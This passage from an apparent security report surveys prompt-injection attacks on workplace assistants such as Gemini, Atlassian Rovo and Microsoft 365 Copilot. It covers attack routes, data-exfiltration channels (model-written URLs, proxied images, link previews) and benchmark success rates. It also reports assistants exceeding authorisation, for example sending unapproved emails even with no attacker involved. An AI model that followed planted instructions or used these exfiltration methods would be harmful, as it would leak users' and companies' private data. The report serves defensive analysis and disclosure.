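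Google fixed the flaw after Miggo reported it. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* notes that the attack could also create deceptive events. These would be a problem even if the attacker could not see the calendar, because an employee might join a false meeting or open a link in its description.

Google had already dealt with similar attacks. In 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed that an outsider could put instructions to Gemini in the title of an invitation, the subject of an email or the name of a shared file. When the user asked about their emails, events or files, these instructions could make Gemini switch on appliances in the user's home or start a video call that recorded the user. In August 2025, responding to Zenity's separate attack on Gemini, Google told SecurityWeek that it had recently added layered defences that "fix this type of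 issue."

Miggo published its attack five months later. If it ran its tests after Google made that statement, the new defences failed to catch an invitation containing instructions to summarise meetings and create an event, which are everyday tasks for Gemini.

#### GeminiJack

In June 2025, the company Noma Security found an attack called GeminiJack in Gemini Enterprise, a version of the assistant for businesses, and in Vertex AI Search, a Google service for building search tools. The attacker could begin with a shared Google document or an email, as well as a calendar invitation, according to Noma's report, which is quoted in Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration*. The attacker's instructions took effect when an employee ran a routine search, and could expose their company's emails, documents and calendar entries.

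Noma reported GeminiJack to Google on the day it found the flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*. Google changed both products before Noma published its account in December 2025. Noma called the attack zero-click, but SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* makes clear that an employee had to search for something. TechNadu's *New AI-Native Threat* says more precisely that the attack needed no interaction "beyond a normal search."

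News reports of such demonstrations can give the impression that criminals have already stolen data. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes GeminiJack as a hazard because Google fixed it before any known harm. But on the same page, the monitor's explanation for another news article about the same research says that someone exploited the flaw and caused direct harm.

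#### Files that arrive without an upload

Zenity used a shared file to attack ChatGPT when it was connected to a user's Google Drive. The attacker needed only the user's email address to share the document, so the user didn't have to upload anything. The Decoder reports that the document contained tiny white text on a white page, and that the user only had to ask for a summary of a recent meeting for ChatGPT to search their files for secret keys and send them to an outside server. In SecurityWeek's account, the user had to ask ChatGPT to process the malicious file. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw.

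### A file that an employee uploads

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on August 5, 2026, demonstrates an attack on Atlassian's assistant that PromptArmor had only predicted for Slack AI two years earlier. The attacker has no account and places a document where an employee might find it, such as a public website. In PromptArmor's example, the document appears to be a guide to managing a backlog of tasks. An employee uploads it to Rovo and asks for help organising their Jira tickets.

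Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the employee wanted. It also follows instructions hidden in the guide, which tell it to add the contents of tickets and pages to a web address and open that address. This sends the data to the attacker's server, which records it. Rovo then suggests changes to the tickets, and an employee who returns to the conversation later sees only those suggestions.

Rovo did not ask for approval before it opened the address. PromptArmor attributes the failure to a missing check on addresses that the assistant writes itself. A link found in a search result usually existed before the conversation, but an address the assistant has just written can contain anything in the assistant's context.

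#### Why switching off web search did not help

Atlassian lets administrators turn off web search for the whole organisation, and PromptArmor's attack still worked with the search turned off. The setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but left it with a separate tool for opening pages. An administrator could reasonably have believed that the setting cut Rovo off from outside websites.

Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* says that Rovo can use public web pages by default and that administrators can change this. It warns that turning web access off may not block a connected tool, because connected apps have separate settings. That warning is about services such as Slack or Google Drive and does not clearly cover an address that Rovo writes and opens by itself. The Hacker News found the same gap in Atlassian's description of the setting, and notes that PromptArmor's test is the only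 evidence for the bypass.

PromptArmor also found that Rovo displays images whose addresses come from the model's answer. EchoLeak used images to send data out of Copilot, so this could give an attacker a second way to send data out of Rovo. PromptArmor did not demonstrate a complete attack that used it.

#### Whether Atlassian has fixed it

PromptArmor reported the flaw on May 23, 2026. Atlassian thanked the company two days later and assigned a case number. PromptArmor wrote again on June 4 and July 29, received no further answer, and published its findings, saying Rovo was still vulnerable.

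Atlassian had fixed a different flaw in how Rovo handled links on July 8. Neither company has said whether that fix also affected uploaded files, but PromptArmor's statement of August 5 suggests that it did not. The Hacker News found no update when it checked on August 8, and no later fix is on public record, so companies that use Rovo can't assume that Atlassian has closed this route.

In SecurityWeek's *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, an Atlassian spokesperson said that the company was helping customers set up protective controls and investing in further solutions. The spokesperson added that an attack requires a user to give Rovo untrusted content, compared this to phishing, and recommended that customers check that content comes from a trusted source.

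This advice would help an employee who is about to upload a document from an unknown website. It would help less when an attacker has taken over a known supplier's account, or when a document contains hidden text that the employee cannot see. It would not work at all for support tickets, because a company collects those from strangers on purpose.

### Is the Rovo file attack zero-click?

PromptArmor calls its attack zero-click. The Hacker News rejects that label because of the upload, but accepts the narrower claim that the data leaves without the employee separately approving it.

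The objection is persuasive for the attack PromptArmor demonstrated. Unlike the Copilot user in EchoLeak, the employee chose and uploaded the attacker's document, which the newest CVSS standard would probably class as active interaction. Staff training therefore has some chance of preventing the attack.

PromptArmor says the attack does not depend on how the instructions reach Rovo, and lists support tickets, connected services and web pages as other possible sources. If a stranger's ticket worked as well as the uploaded file, the employee would only have to ask an ordinary question, and the label would be as fair as it was for EchoLeak. Cato's demonstration makes this plausible, but it used a different assistant and wrote the stolen data into the ticket instead of opening a web address.

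The dispute affects how a company sets its security priorities. A security team that reads "zero-click" might conclude that any stranger can steal its Jira data at will, while one that reads "requires an upload" might conclude that careful staff are enough protection. But the same text may also come in through the company's own support portal.

### A link that contains the attacker's question

Many assistants accept a question inside a web address, so a company can put a button on its intranet that opens the assistant with a useful question already typed in. An outsider can also make a link like this, so that an employee who clicks it opens the assistant with a question the outsider wrote.

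The data security company Varonis found that an attacker could use a link to open Rovo with instructions that Rovo then carried out automatically (*RovoBlast*, 2026). The employee had to be signed in, as most would be during a working day, and had to click the link once. Rovo did not display a warning, ask for confirmation or mark the conversation as started by an outside link.

In the ticket, calendar and file attacks, the model received the attacker's words as material for a task and wrongly treated them as commands. In RovoBlast, when the employee clicked a link, Atlassian's software put the attacker's words where the employee's question belongs. The model was right to treat text there as a request from the user. The mistake was in the software, which did not distinguish questions the employee had typed from those that came from a link.

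Defences against planted documents therefore do little against links. A model that ignored every command in retrieved text would still have followed the commands in the link, because they did not come from retrieved text. Marking each passage with its source would not have helped either, since the link's text would have been marked "user".

NIST's two categories fit this case poorly. The text enters the system as in direct prompt injection, but a third party wrote it, as in indirect injection.

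Attacks through links are easier to prevent than attacks through planted documents. The software can always detect whether a question came from a link, so it can hold the question until the employee has read it and pressed a key.

#### What RovoBlast could reach

Rovo could search Jira, Confluence and any other services the company had connected, and Atlassian offers connectors for more than 50. When Varonis asked Rovo what it could read, the list included Slack, Google's and Microsoft's office software, databases and uploaded files. The attacker could get only what the employee who clicked was allowed to open.

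*One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, a report by a researcher using the name loacker, describes a test that took a secret key from a private Confluence page. The report is on Bugcrowd, a service through which companies pay people who report flaws. The test used a link containing text that asked the assistant, Rovo, for help with a harmless-looking task and never openly told it to send data away. The task required Rovo to fetch an image from the attacker's server, and the image's address contained the key.

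Varonis's own article focuses on a different way to get data out, a Rovo function called ResearchAgent that browses websites in several steps without supervision. It could collect internal material and send it to an outside site in a single run. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* notes that the record of such a run would look like ordinary research. SecurityWeek lists three demonstrations, which took Confluence pages, Jira tickets and personal data from SharePoint.

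The attacker did not need to know much about the victim's company. Links to Rovo normally include an identifier for the organisation, but Varonis found that an attacker could leave it blank. Atlassian's software then sent the employee to their own organisation. One link could therefore work on employees of many companies, and an attacker could send it by email, chat or any other kind of message.

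Varonis describes Rovo's defences against such instructions as "almost non-existent" and says its researchers needed few or no tricks to get past them. The Bugcrowd record suggests the defences were slightly stronger, because the researcher avoided making a direct request so as to get around the model's safeguards.

#### Atlassian's response to RovoBlast

Atlassian received the report on November 4, 2025, confirmed it on January 6, 2026, and paid $6,000. Bugcrowd's record lists the flaw as P2, its second-highest priority. Atlassian deployed the fix on July 8, and the researcher confirmed that it worked. The fix came just over eight months after the report, which was slower than Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak.

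Links of this kind no longer insert instructions that Rovo runs automatically. Varonis presented the attack at the DEF CON security conference in August.

Varonis adds that the danger was greater because companies cannot fully uninstall Rovo. Atlassian confirms that customers cannot remove the Rovo apps, but says that administrators can turn off the features that use AI. Rovo's ordinary, non-AI search stays on. Varonis therefore understates what customers could do about the danger.

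### SearchLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Two months before it published RovoBlast, Varonis disclosed a similar attack, *SearchLeak* (2026), on the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's emails, meetings and files. The attacker sent an employee a link that led to a genuine Microsoft address and contained instructions for Copilot. One click opened Copilot, which followed the instructions, searched the employee's mailbox and sent what it found to the attacker.

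The link was hard to recognise as an attack because its address was genuine. Security software often assesses a link by its domain, and this domain belonged to Microsoft. An employee who checked the address before clicking would have seen a familiar name followed by a long string of characters.

SearchLeak could work only if three safeguards failed. The first failure was the same as in RovoBlast. Copilot treated text in the link as instructions, although Microsoft had meant that text to be a search query.

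The second was that Copilot's software made any web code in an answer harmless only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already sent an image request containing the stolen data before the protection took effect.

The third failure closely resembles the last step of EchoLeak. Microsoft's list of approved image servers included its search engine, Bing, which can fetch an image from any address it is given. The browser contacted Bing, which then contacted the attacker's server. Microsoft had closed the Teams route that Aim used in 2025, but a year later another approved service could be used the same way.

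In Varonis's demonstration, Copilot sent out the subject line of an email. That can be enough for an attacker, because some services put login codes there. Copilot could also search the employee's calendar and any files the employee could access in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage services. The employee might notice Copilot working on a question they had not asked, but by then Copilot would already have sent the data.

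Microsoft has fixed the flaw on its own servers. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had misused it. The article also disputes the severity score of 7.5 that The Hacker News had attributed to NIST's National Vulnerability Database, because The Next Web found a score of 6.5, based on identical ratings, in both the database and Microsoft's own record. The database may have changed its entry between the two reports.

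Varonis had found the same weakness in the personal version of Copilot and named that attack Reprompt. It reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft released a fix in January 2026. The fix did not protect the business version. Varonis was surprised that the method worked there, because that version was supposed to have stronger protections.

### Missing CVE numbers and commercial interests

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both have CVE numbers in the public register of software flaws. The Hacker News searched on August 8, 2026, and found no number for either Rovo attack. Many security teams use these numbers to track which flaws affect their software, and a team that relied on them alone would have missed both Rovo attacks. The lack of a number doesn't indicate how serious a flaw is, but it does mean that neither Rovo attack had an official severity score that a team could compare with Microsoft's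 scores for Copilot.

Several of the companies that found these flaws sell protection against them. In its article, Cato recommends one of its own products, which can block an assistant's attempts to create or edit records. PromptArmor ends its article with an advertisement for its monitoring service, and Varonis invites readers to book a demonstration of its software. Such companies benefit from giving flaws alarming names and from using the term "zero-click" loosely.

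Their commercial interest is a reason to check the claims, and for most of these attacks the vendor's response supports them. Atlassian paid for the RovoBlast report and changed its servers, Microsoft registered SearchLeak and labelled it critical, and Google and Salesforce said they had made repairs. The evidence is thinner for Cato's ticket attack and PromptArmor's file attack, because no vendor has publicly confirmed the details. Atlassian did acknowledge to SecurityWeek that a user can expose Rovo to prompt injection by giving it untrusted content, which is the central step of PromptArmor's attack. Its statement did not address the claim that the attack works with web search switched off, which any Rovo customer could test with a harmless file and their own web server.

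## How does stolen data reach an attacker who cannot see the assistant's answer?

An outsider cannot see the assistant's answer in a channel, as a member might, so they need software or a person to send the data out of the workspace.

Most ways of getting the data out work like the Slack AI attack, in which the model added private data to a web address on the attacker's site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly record the full address of each request, so any program that requests such an address delivers the data to the attacker.

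The table covers only what happens after the model has followed the planted text. In most cases, an employee has already asked the assistant something by that point.

| Exit route | What sends the data out | Does a person take part? | Control that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link in the answer | The employee's browser | Yes, by clicking | Removing links to unapproved addresses before the answer appears |
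| An image in an answer or message | The browser or mail program that displays it | Only by having it on screen | Loading images only from approved servers, none of which fetches other addresses |
| A tool that opens web pages | The assistant's own software | No | Refusing addresses that the model has written itself |
| A link preview | The chat service's server | No | Turning previews off for messages the assistant posts |
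| A record the outsider can read, such as a ticket or a shared event | The assistant's connector, which writes the data there | No, unless the connector asks for approval | Blocking such writing, or requiring approval for it |

### Images, saved files and messages to oneself

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used images, and both got past Microsoft's list of approved image servers because a service on the list fetched the attacker's address itself. Varonis therefore advises security teams to check such lists for any service that fetches addresses supplied by users. It also says software should make an answer safe as it appears on the screen, because afterwards is too late.

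The same weakness returned within months. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new ways to get data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, each started by an email from outside. Simonovich works at Cato Networks, which in September 2025 bought Aim Security, the company that found EchoLeak. The first route again used an image that Bing fetched and passed on to the attacker's server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

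In the second route, Copilot put an address containing confidential data into a file. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot saved the file to OneDrive or SharePoint, where Microsoft's background software opened the address, even if the chat had already ended. Limits on which images the employee's browser may load don't prevent this, because the browser doesn't make the request. The third route used the isolated environment where Copilot runs code. According to Microsoft's documentation, this environment blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers found a way around the block.

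Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, 2026, and Microsoft patched them between September 17 and November 15. Cato knew of no affected customers.

Images can also leak data when a program other than the assistant loads them. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft assistant that carries out longer tasks, normally asks for approval before it sends an email or a Teams message. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found in May 2026 that Cowork did not ask when the recipient was the employee it was working for. These messages could leak data, even though the employee can already see everything the assistant can, because they could contain an image from an outside server. When the employee opened the message in Teams or Outlook, the image request went to the attacker.

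An address holds only a limited amount of text, but Cowork could obtain download links that work for anyone who has them, so an attacker who received a link could download the whole file. In PromptArmor's test, the employee had uploaded a skill, a file of reusable instructions for the assistant, and 5 of its 81 lines were hostile. The attack worked in all five trials. Administrators can block downloads from SharePoint, but employees then cannot print or sync the affected files or open them in Word or Excel.

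### Tools that open web pages

PromptArmor's uploaded file got data out because Atlassian's Rovo would open an address that it had just written. OpenAI considers it insufficient to let a tool open only well-known websites, because many legitimate sites forward visitors to other sites, and because a strict list causes so many warnings that people learn to click through them. Such lists can also contain mistakes. Willison noted in November 2025 that Antigravity, Google's assistant for programmers, came with a list of permitted sites that included one where anyone can record incoming requests.

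OpenAI instead checks the exact address. ChatGPT opens it automatically only if a separate program, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that address on the public web. An address ending in an employee's password should not appear on the public web. If the program has not found the address, ChatGPT tries another website or shows the user a warning.

Anthropic's page-fetching tool for developers has a simpler rule, under which Claude can open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Willison points out that many applications paste outside text into the user's message, so an attacker's address may be allowed. The rule still prevents Claude from adding private data to an address, a step most of these attacks require.

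An attacker can sometimes extract data without having the assistant construct new web addresses. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that supplied a ready-made address for each character, so that the sequence of requests spelled out the data.

### Link previews

When someone posts a link in a chat, the chat service often fetches the page and shows its title and a picture below the message. Developers call this unfurling. The security researcher Johann Rehberger pointed out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Embrace The Red, 2024) that Slack does it by default for links posted by people and by apps.

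Slack's server requests a link as soon as the message containing it appears. If planted text has made an assistant post a link with private data in its address, the attacker may have the data before anyone in the channel has read the message, so avoiding unfamiliar links may not prevent the leak.

#### The deprecated Slack connector

When Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, it published several example connectors, including one that let an assistant read and post Slack messages. Rehberger found that this connector left link previews on. Restricting the connector to posting in a single private channel does not change where Slack sends its preview requests. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* explains that users who set this restriction might not expect a leak, and might let the assistant post there without approval, because only colleagues would see the messages.

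In one demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document and post the summary for the team. The document contained instructions to copy the latest message from another channel into a link and post it in the team's private channel. Claude did so, and Slack's preview request delivered the message to Rehberger's server. In another demonstration, a source code file contained instructions in invisible characters, and Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, leaked an API key the same way.

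Rehberger reported the flaw on May 27, 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later, though Embrace The Red says it is unclear whether the report was the reason. Anthropic had no plans to patch the flaw and agreed to its publication. The connector still had more than 14,000 downloads a week, but the number of affected organisations is unknown because one organisation's automated systems can download it many times.

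Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (2025) confirms that no fixed version of the connector exists. Organisations that still use it can close the route by changing two settings in its code, one for link previews and one for previews of images and other media. Rehberger's first recommendation is to use only connectors made by the product's vendor, which are more likely to receive fixes.

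The public register lists the flaw as CVE-2025-34072, with a severity score of 9.3 (INCIBE, *CVE-2025-34072*, 2025). EchoLeak has the same score, but under an older version of the scoring system. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* shows that the rating for CVE-2025-34072 assumes no user interaction, although in both demonstrations the user gave the assistant the attacker's file. The rating also assumes serious damage to the integrity and availability of other systems, which the description of the flaw doesn't mention. Rehberger scored the flaw at 7.5, which seems closer to what the demonstrations support.

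#### PromptArmor's comparison

In February 2026, PromptArmor set up a public test to find out which combinations of chat service and assistant had this problem. Volunteers had their assistants post a link to PromptArmor's test site, which recorded any preview request and the data in it. They could then report which assistant and chat service they had used, or that no preview had appeared.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw was exposed by default when people used it through Telegram. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Slack with certain bots and Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building assistants, as unsafe combinations. Volunteers reported that other combinations were safe.

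These results are useful as a list of combinations to check, but they don't provide rates because PromptArmor did not choose the participants. A combination that one volunteer reported as safe may have been safe only because of that person's settings. The test also did not measure how often planted text makes an assistant post such a link.

OpenClaw users can turn off link previews for Telegram by setting "linkPreview" to false in OpenClaw's configuration file. With previews off, data no longer reached the test site. But the link remains in the message, so an employee can still send the data by clicking it.

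Apostol writes that PromptArmor holds the chat services largely responsible for a solution. PromptArmor itself divides the work. It asks chat services to offer a preview setting, and assistant developers to use it or let users choose. It would also like chat services to let people turn off previews in individual channels where assistants post, which would keep previews for colleagues who share links elsewhere.

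### Harms that need no exit route

Willison wrote in September 2025 that the exit route is generally the easiest of the three conditions for data theft to remove. Eight months later, *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) called preventing such theft the biggest challenge in designing AI agents. Both can be true because blocking a known exit is ordinary programming, but finding every exit is hard in a product that keeps gaining features.

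Suppose an organisation did find and close every exit. In the earlier invented example, the risk of data theft for an employee who asked 100 questions was about 4.4%. With no exit, x is zero and so is the risk. But an attacker who only wants the assistant to give a false answer doesn't need x at all. With the other figures unchanged, the chance that the employee receives at least one answer shaped by the attacker is

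0.9 × (1 − (1 − 0.02 × 0.05)^100) ≈ 8.6%

Blocking the routes by which data can leave does not change this risk. It depends on the employee believing the answer, but people use an assistant so they don't have to read the sources themselves. OpenAI says its check on web addresses does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy or that a site won't try to manipulate the user.

The assistant can also pass on a phishing link, as Slack AI did in PromptArmor's second demonstration in 2024. An employee who would distrust such a link in a stranger's email may trust it in an answer from the company's own assistant. Cato found a similar problem in HashJack, which attacks browsers' built-in assistants by hiding instructions in the addresses of otherwise trusted pages. Belshaw's *You'll not catch me using an 'AI browser' any time soon* quotes a report by The Register that some assistants could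 be made to send out data, while more passive ones could still display malicious links or misleading instructions. Microsoft and Perplexity fixed their browsers, but Google classed the behaviour as intended and of low severity.

A filter that removes outside links would stop some of these leaks, but not an answer that gives a false telephone number for the IT help desk. An employee who calls the number and reads out a password gives it directly to the attacker.

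An assistant that can write to company systems can also change or delete records. In Zenity's attack on Salesforce, Einstein replaced customers' contact details, and Willison notes that the ticket attack on Atlassian's connector could alter internal data as well as steal it. Controls on exits can miss these attacks because they check for private data leaving the company. When an assistant changes a supplier's bank account number, it copies the attacker's number from an email into the company's finance system. A command to delete a file need not contain any private data either.

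Deleting the attacker's email afterwards does not restore the record. The assistant may later retrieve the false account number and present it as the company's own information, with nothing to connect it to the attacker.

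## How often do these attacks work, and are criminals using them?

Most public evidence about attacks on workplace assistants comes from demonstrations, in which researchers make an attack work against a product and report it to the vendor. New demonstrations appear regularly. In August 2026, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts*, a researcher at the security company Adversa devised an attack on Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant, using encrypted instructions on a web page. When a user asked for a summary, Grok decrypted the instructions, followed them and sent out the user's personal data. Safeguards that scan the page miss the instructions because they are still encrypted at that point. Another demonstration that week took a password from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

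A few successful demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often. PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork worked in all five trials, but an attack with a 55% success rate would also succeed five times in a row in about one in 20 such tests. Measuring a success rate takes many trials under fixed conditions. Even an accurate rate isn't evidence that criminals use the method, which has to come from attacks found outside the laboratory.

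### Email and group chat in LivePI

The LivePI benchmark, which Zhao and colleagues last updated in May 2026, compares several channels in one set-up. They ran OpenClaw on a rented server with a working Gmail account, chat accounts, files and a cryptocurrency wallet. Each of the 169 test cases combined a channel, a style of attack and one of five harmful goals: sending out wallet files, emailing a summary of the inbox to a stranger, switching off the firewall, running a downloaded program or transferring cryptocurrency. The team counted an attack as successful only if the planted content influenced the assistant and the harm took place, which they checked in places such as the sent mail and the transaction records.

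| Where the attack was placed (cases per model) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email (50) | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Document on the assistant's computer (50) | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository (4) | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial (50) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
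| All cases (169) | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The figures in the bottom row depend heavily on how many cases the team wrote for each channel. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat. Without them, the success rate against it would be about 2% instead of 10.7%.

The group-chat attacker also had more power than an outsider. They belonged to the chat and addressed the assistant by name, which OpenClaw's default setting let anyone in the group do. A guest who is allowed to give commands to Claude Tag has similar power. For a stranger who can only send email, the relevant success rates are 2% to 20%.

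Those rates are rough. Each model faced 50 email cases, ten styles of attack for each of the five goals, and faced each case once. If the cases were a random sample, one success would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 11%, so the difference between one successful attack on Claude and three on Kimi may be luck. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs would make the uncertainty clearer.

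The team also set its attacks in advance. It chose its ten written styles from a catalogue of 77 after pilot runs, and did not rewrite emails that failed against a model.

### An attacker who rewrites the email

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured how much it helps attackers to rewrite their emails. They tested an email assistant that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could send messages, although the user had asked it only to read and summarise. The emails contained none of the usual injection phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. With emails written in advance, the assistant sent an unauthorised message in 0.67% of cases.

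The researchers then had a second model write the emails. It knew the assistant's standing instructions and could revise each email up to 15 times, with feedback on how the assistant had interpreted the previous version. It made three separate series of attempts at each of 150 scenarios, and the success rate rose to 96.7%.

Retrying explains only part of that rise, since the attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. The most common method was to quote a forged earlier message in which the user gave permission. The assistant treated the quotation as the user's own words. When given one of the original emails, the same assistant had attributed the claim of permission to someone other than the user and flagged the email as an injection.

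The 96.7% success rate measures how often attacks got the assistant to send any email it had no permission to send, not how often they stole data. An email that only confirmed that a contract had arrived counted as a success.

The attacker also had feedback that an outsider emailing a company would not get. An outsider may be able to make up for this by buying the same product and testing attacks on it. The tests need not use the same model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails written against Claude and sent them unchanged to assistants running on other models. The emails worked in 92.6% of cases against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

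Some assistants send unauthorised email even without an attacker. In another test, a colleague forwarded an outside contact's email and asked for an internal task, which the user had authorised, and a reply to the contact, which the user had not authorised. GPT-5.2 sent the outside reply in 65% of the 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. A stranger could presumably exploit this behaviour by writing something that an employee is likely to forward.

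#### Does the argument support the title?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* makes a claim about the future as well as about these tests, and supports it with a short proof in an appendix. If an honest email and a false one look identical to the assistant even after it has made every available check, it must act on both with the same probability, p. It therefore carries out the attack with probability p and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. Setting p to 10% would stop nine out of ten attacks and the same share of honest requests.

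The proof applies only where such a pair of emails exists. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that whether one exists depends on the checks available to the assistant and on how an organisation uses the assistant. An assistant that asks the user whether they gave permission can tell the two emails apart, but asking interrupts the user.

The argument therefore supports the cautious "may" in the title. An assistant that works alone and can't check the claims it receives will accept some false ones or reject some true ones. The proof doesn't establish how often attackers succeed.

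### What the developers' system cards report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, is dated July 24. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a benchmark of indirect injection. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 2.0% of the time. The figures for the previous version, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%.

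Anthropic also reported results for other companies' models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant of these, and 20.0% of the time against the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. That was only slightly better than the 20.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5. Anthropic competes with these companies, but LivePI, a university study, also found an earlier Claude model the most resistant of the five it tested. Newer models have since replaced most of those in both comparisons.

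Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall rate in LivePI. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on."

#### Retrying and adapting

If every attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 3.0% of the time. The same calculation gives 7.2% for Opus 4.8. Both measured rates are lower, which suggests that the attempts were not independent and some attacks kept failing no matter how often the attacker repeated them.

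The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, shows the same pattern much more strongly. VentureBeat reports a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If the attempts were independent, success would have been almost certain well before the 200th, so about a fifth of the targets apparently resisted every attempt. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards. A model's "injection rate" therefore means little without the setting and the number of attempts.

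An attacker who changes an attack after each failure also learns more than one who repeats it. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reports a 0.41% success rate for these adaptive attacks on coding tasks, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The model is very resistant if 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked, but if it is the chance per attempt, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time.

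The same card covers a second model, Mythos 5. Anthropic reports that it had the best result up to then on an outside injection benchmark by the testing company Gray Swan. Zhao and colleagues describe ART, a benchmark used for that card. Its creators built it from 1.8 million attacks that people submitted in a public competition. People write more inventive attacks than templates produce, but attacks written against older models may fail against a newer model even when new attacks would succeed. The small public sample of ART no longer works on the leading models.

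### Why a rate of 0.2% can still be too high

An outsider can send a thousand emails for almost nothing. Suppose 1,000 employees' assistants each read a hostile email once, and each has a 0.2% chance of following its instructions. On average, two assistants will follow them, and the chance that at least one does is 86%.

For a theft to succeed, the email must also arrive and the assistant must have a way to send data out, as in the four-step formula. If 90% of the emails arrive and half of the assistants that follow the instructions get data out, the chance of at least one theft falls to 59%. With 10,000 recipients, the attacker could expect about nine thefts. As in the earlier examples, the chance of at least one theft is lower if identical emails tend to fail together.

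A company needs to know how many attempts it will face, which a success rate per attempt doesn't show. A test that stops at 15 attempts is realistic for an attacker who writes to one small team, but much too short for one who writes to every customer of a popular product.

### Why laboratory rates do not transfer to products

In LivePI, the user asked the assistant to check the five latest emails and reply, so the assistant was certain to read the hostile one. In a real mailbox, a hostile email may sit for months without matching any question the user asks. The vendor's filters may also remove it, or the attack may fail because the assistant has no way to send data out. These factors would make the success rate lower in a product than in the laboratory.

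Other differences raise the rate. Aim's researchers spent about three months on Copilot before they reported EchoLeak, whereas LivePI's attackers did not study a particular product. A product can also have faults that make the model's resistance irrelevant, as Rovo did when it treated the text in a link as the employee's question.

How often an attack works depends partly on the format in which software passes content to the model. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) had 13 models summarise web pages that contained real injections, in 5,200 trials. When the software reduced the pages to plain text, the models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials, with the highest rates among smaller models. When it kept the pages' structure, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

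At the other extreme, *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, by Gibney of the security company Forcepoint, describes a test of an email summariser with no protection around its model. The hidden text took control every time. Gibney calls this a laboratory proof of concept. It shows what can happen to a company that builds its own summariser without safeguards, but gives little information about Copilot or Gemini.

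### What researchers have found on the open web

Three security teams published evidence of real injections in spring 2026. All three looked at web pages, which anyone can search, and the injections they found were mostly aimed at AI agents that browse, summarise or collect those pages.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published its report on March 3, according to VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*. Its most convincing criminal example was a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The page contained 24 attempts, most of them hidden, to get an AI system that checks advertisements to approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working against a system in use.

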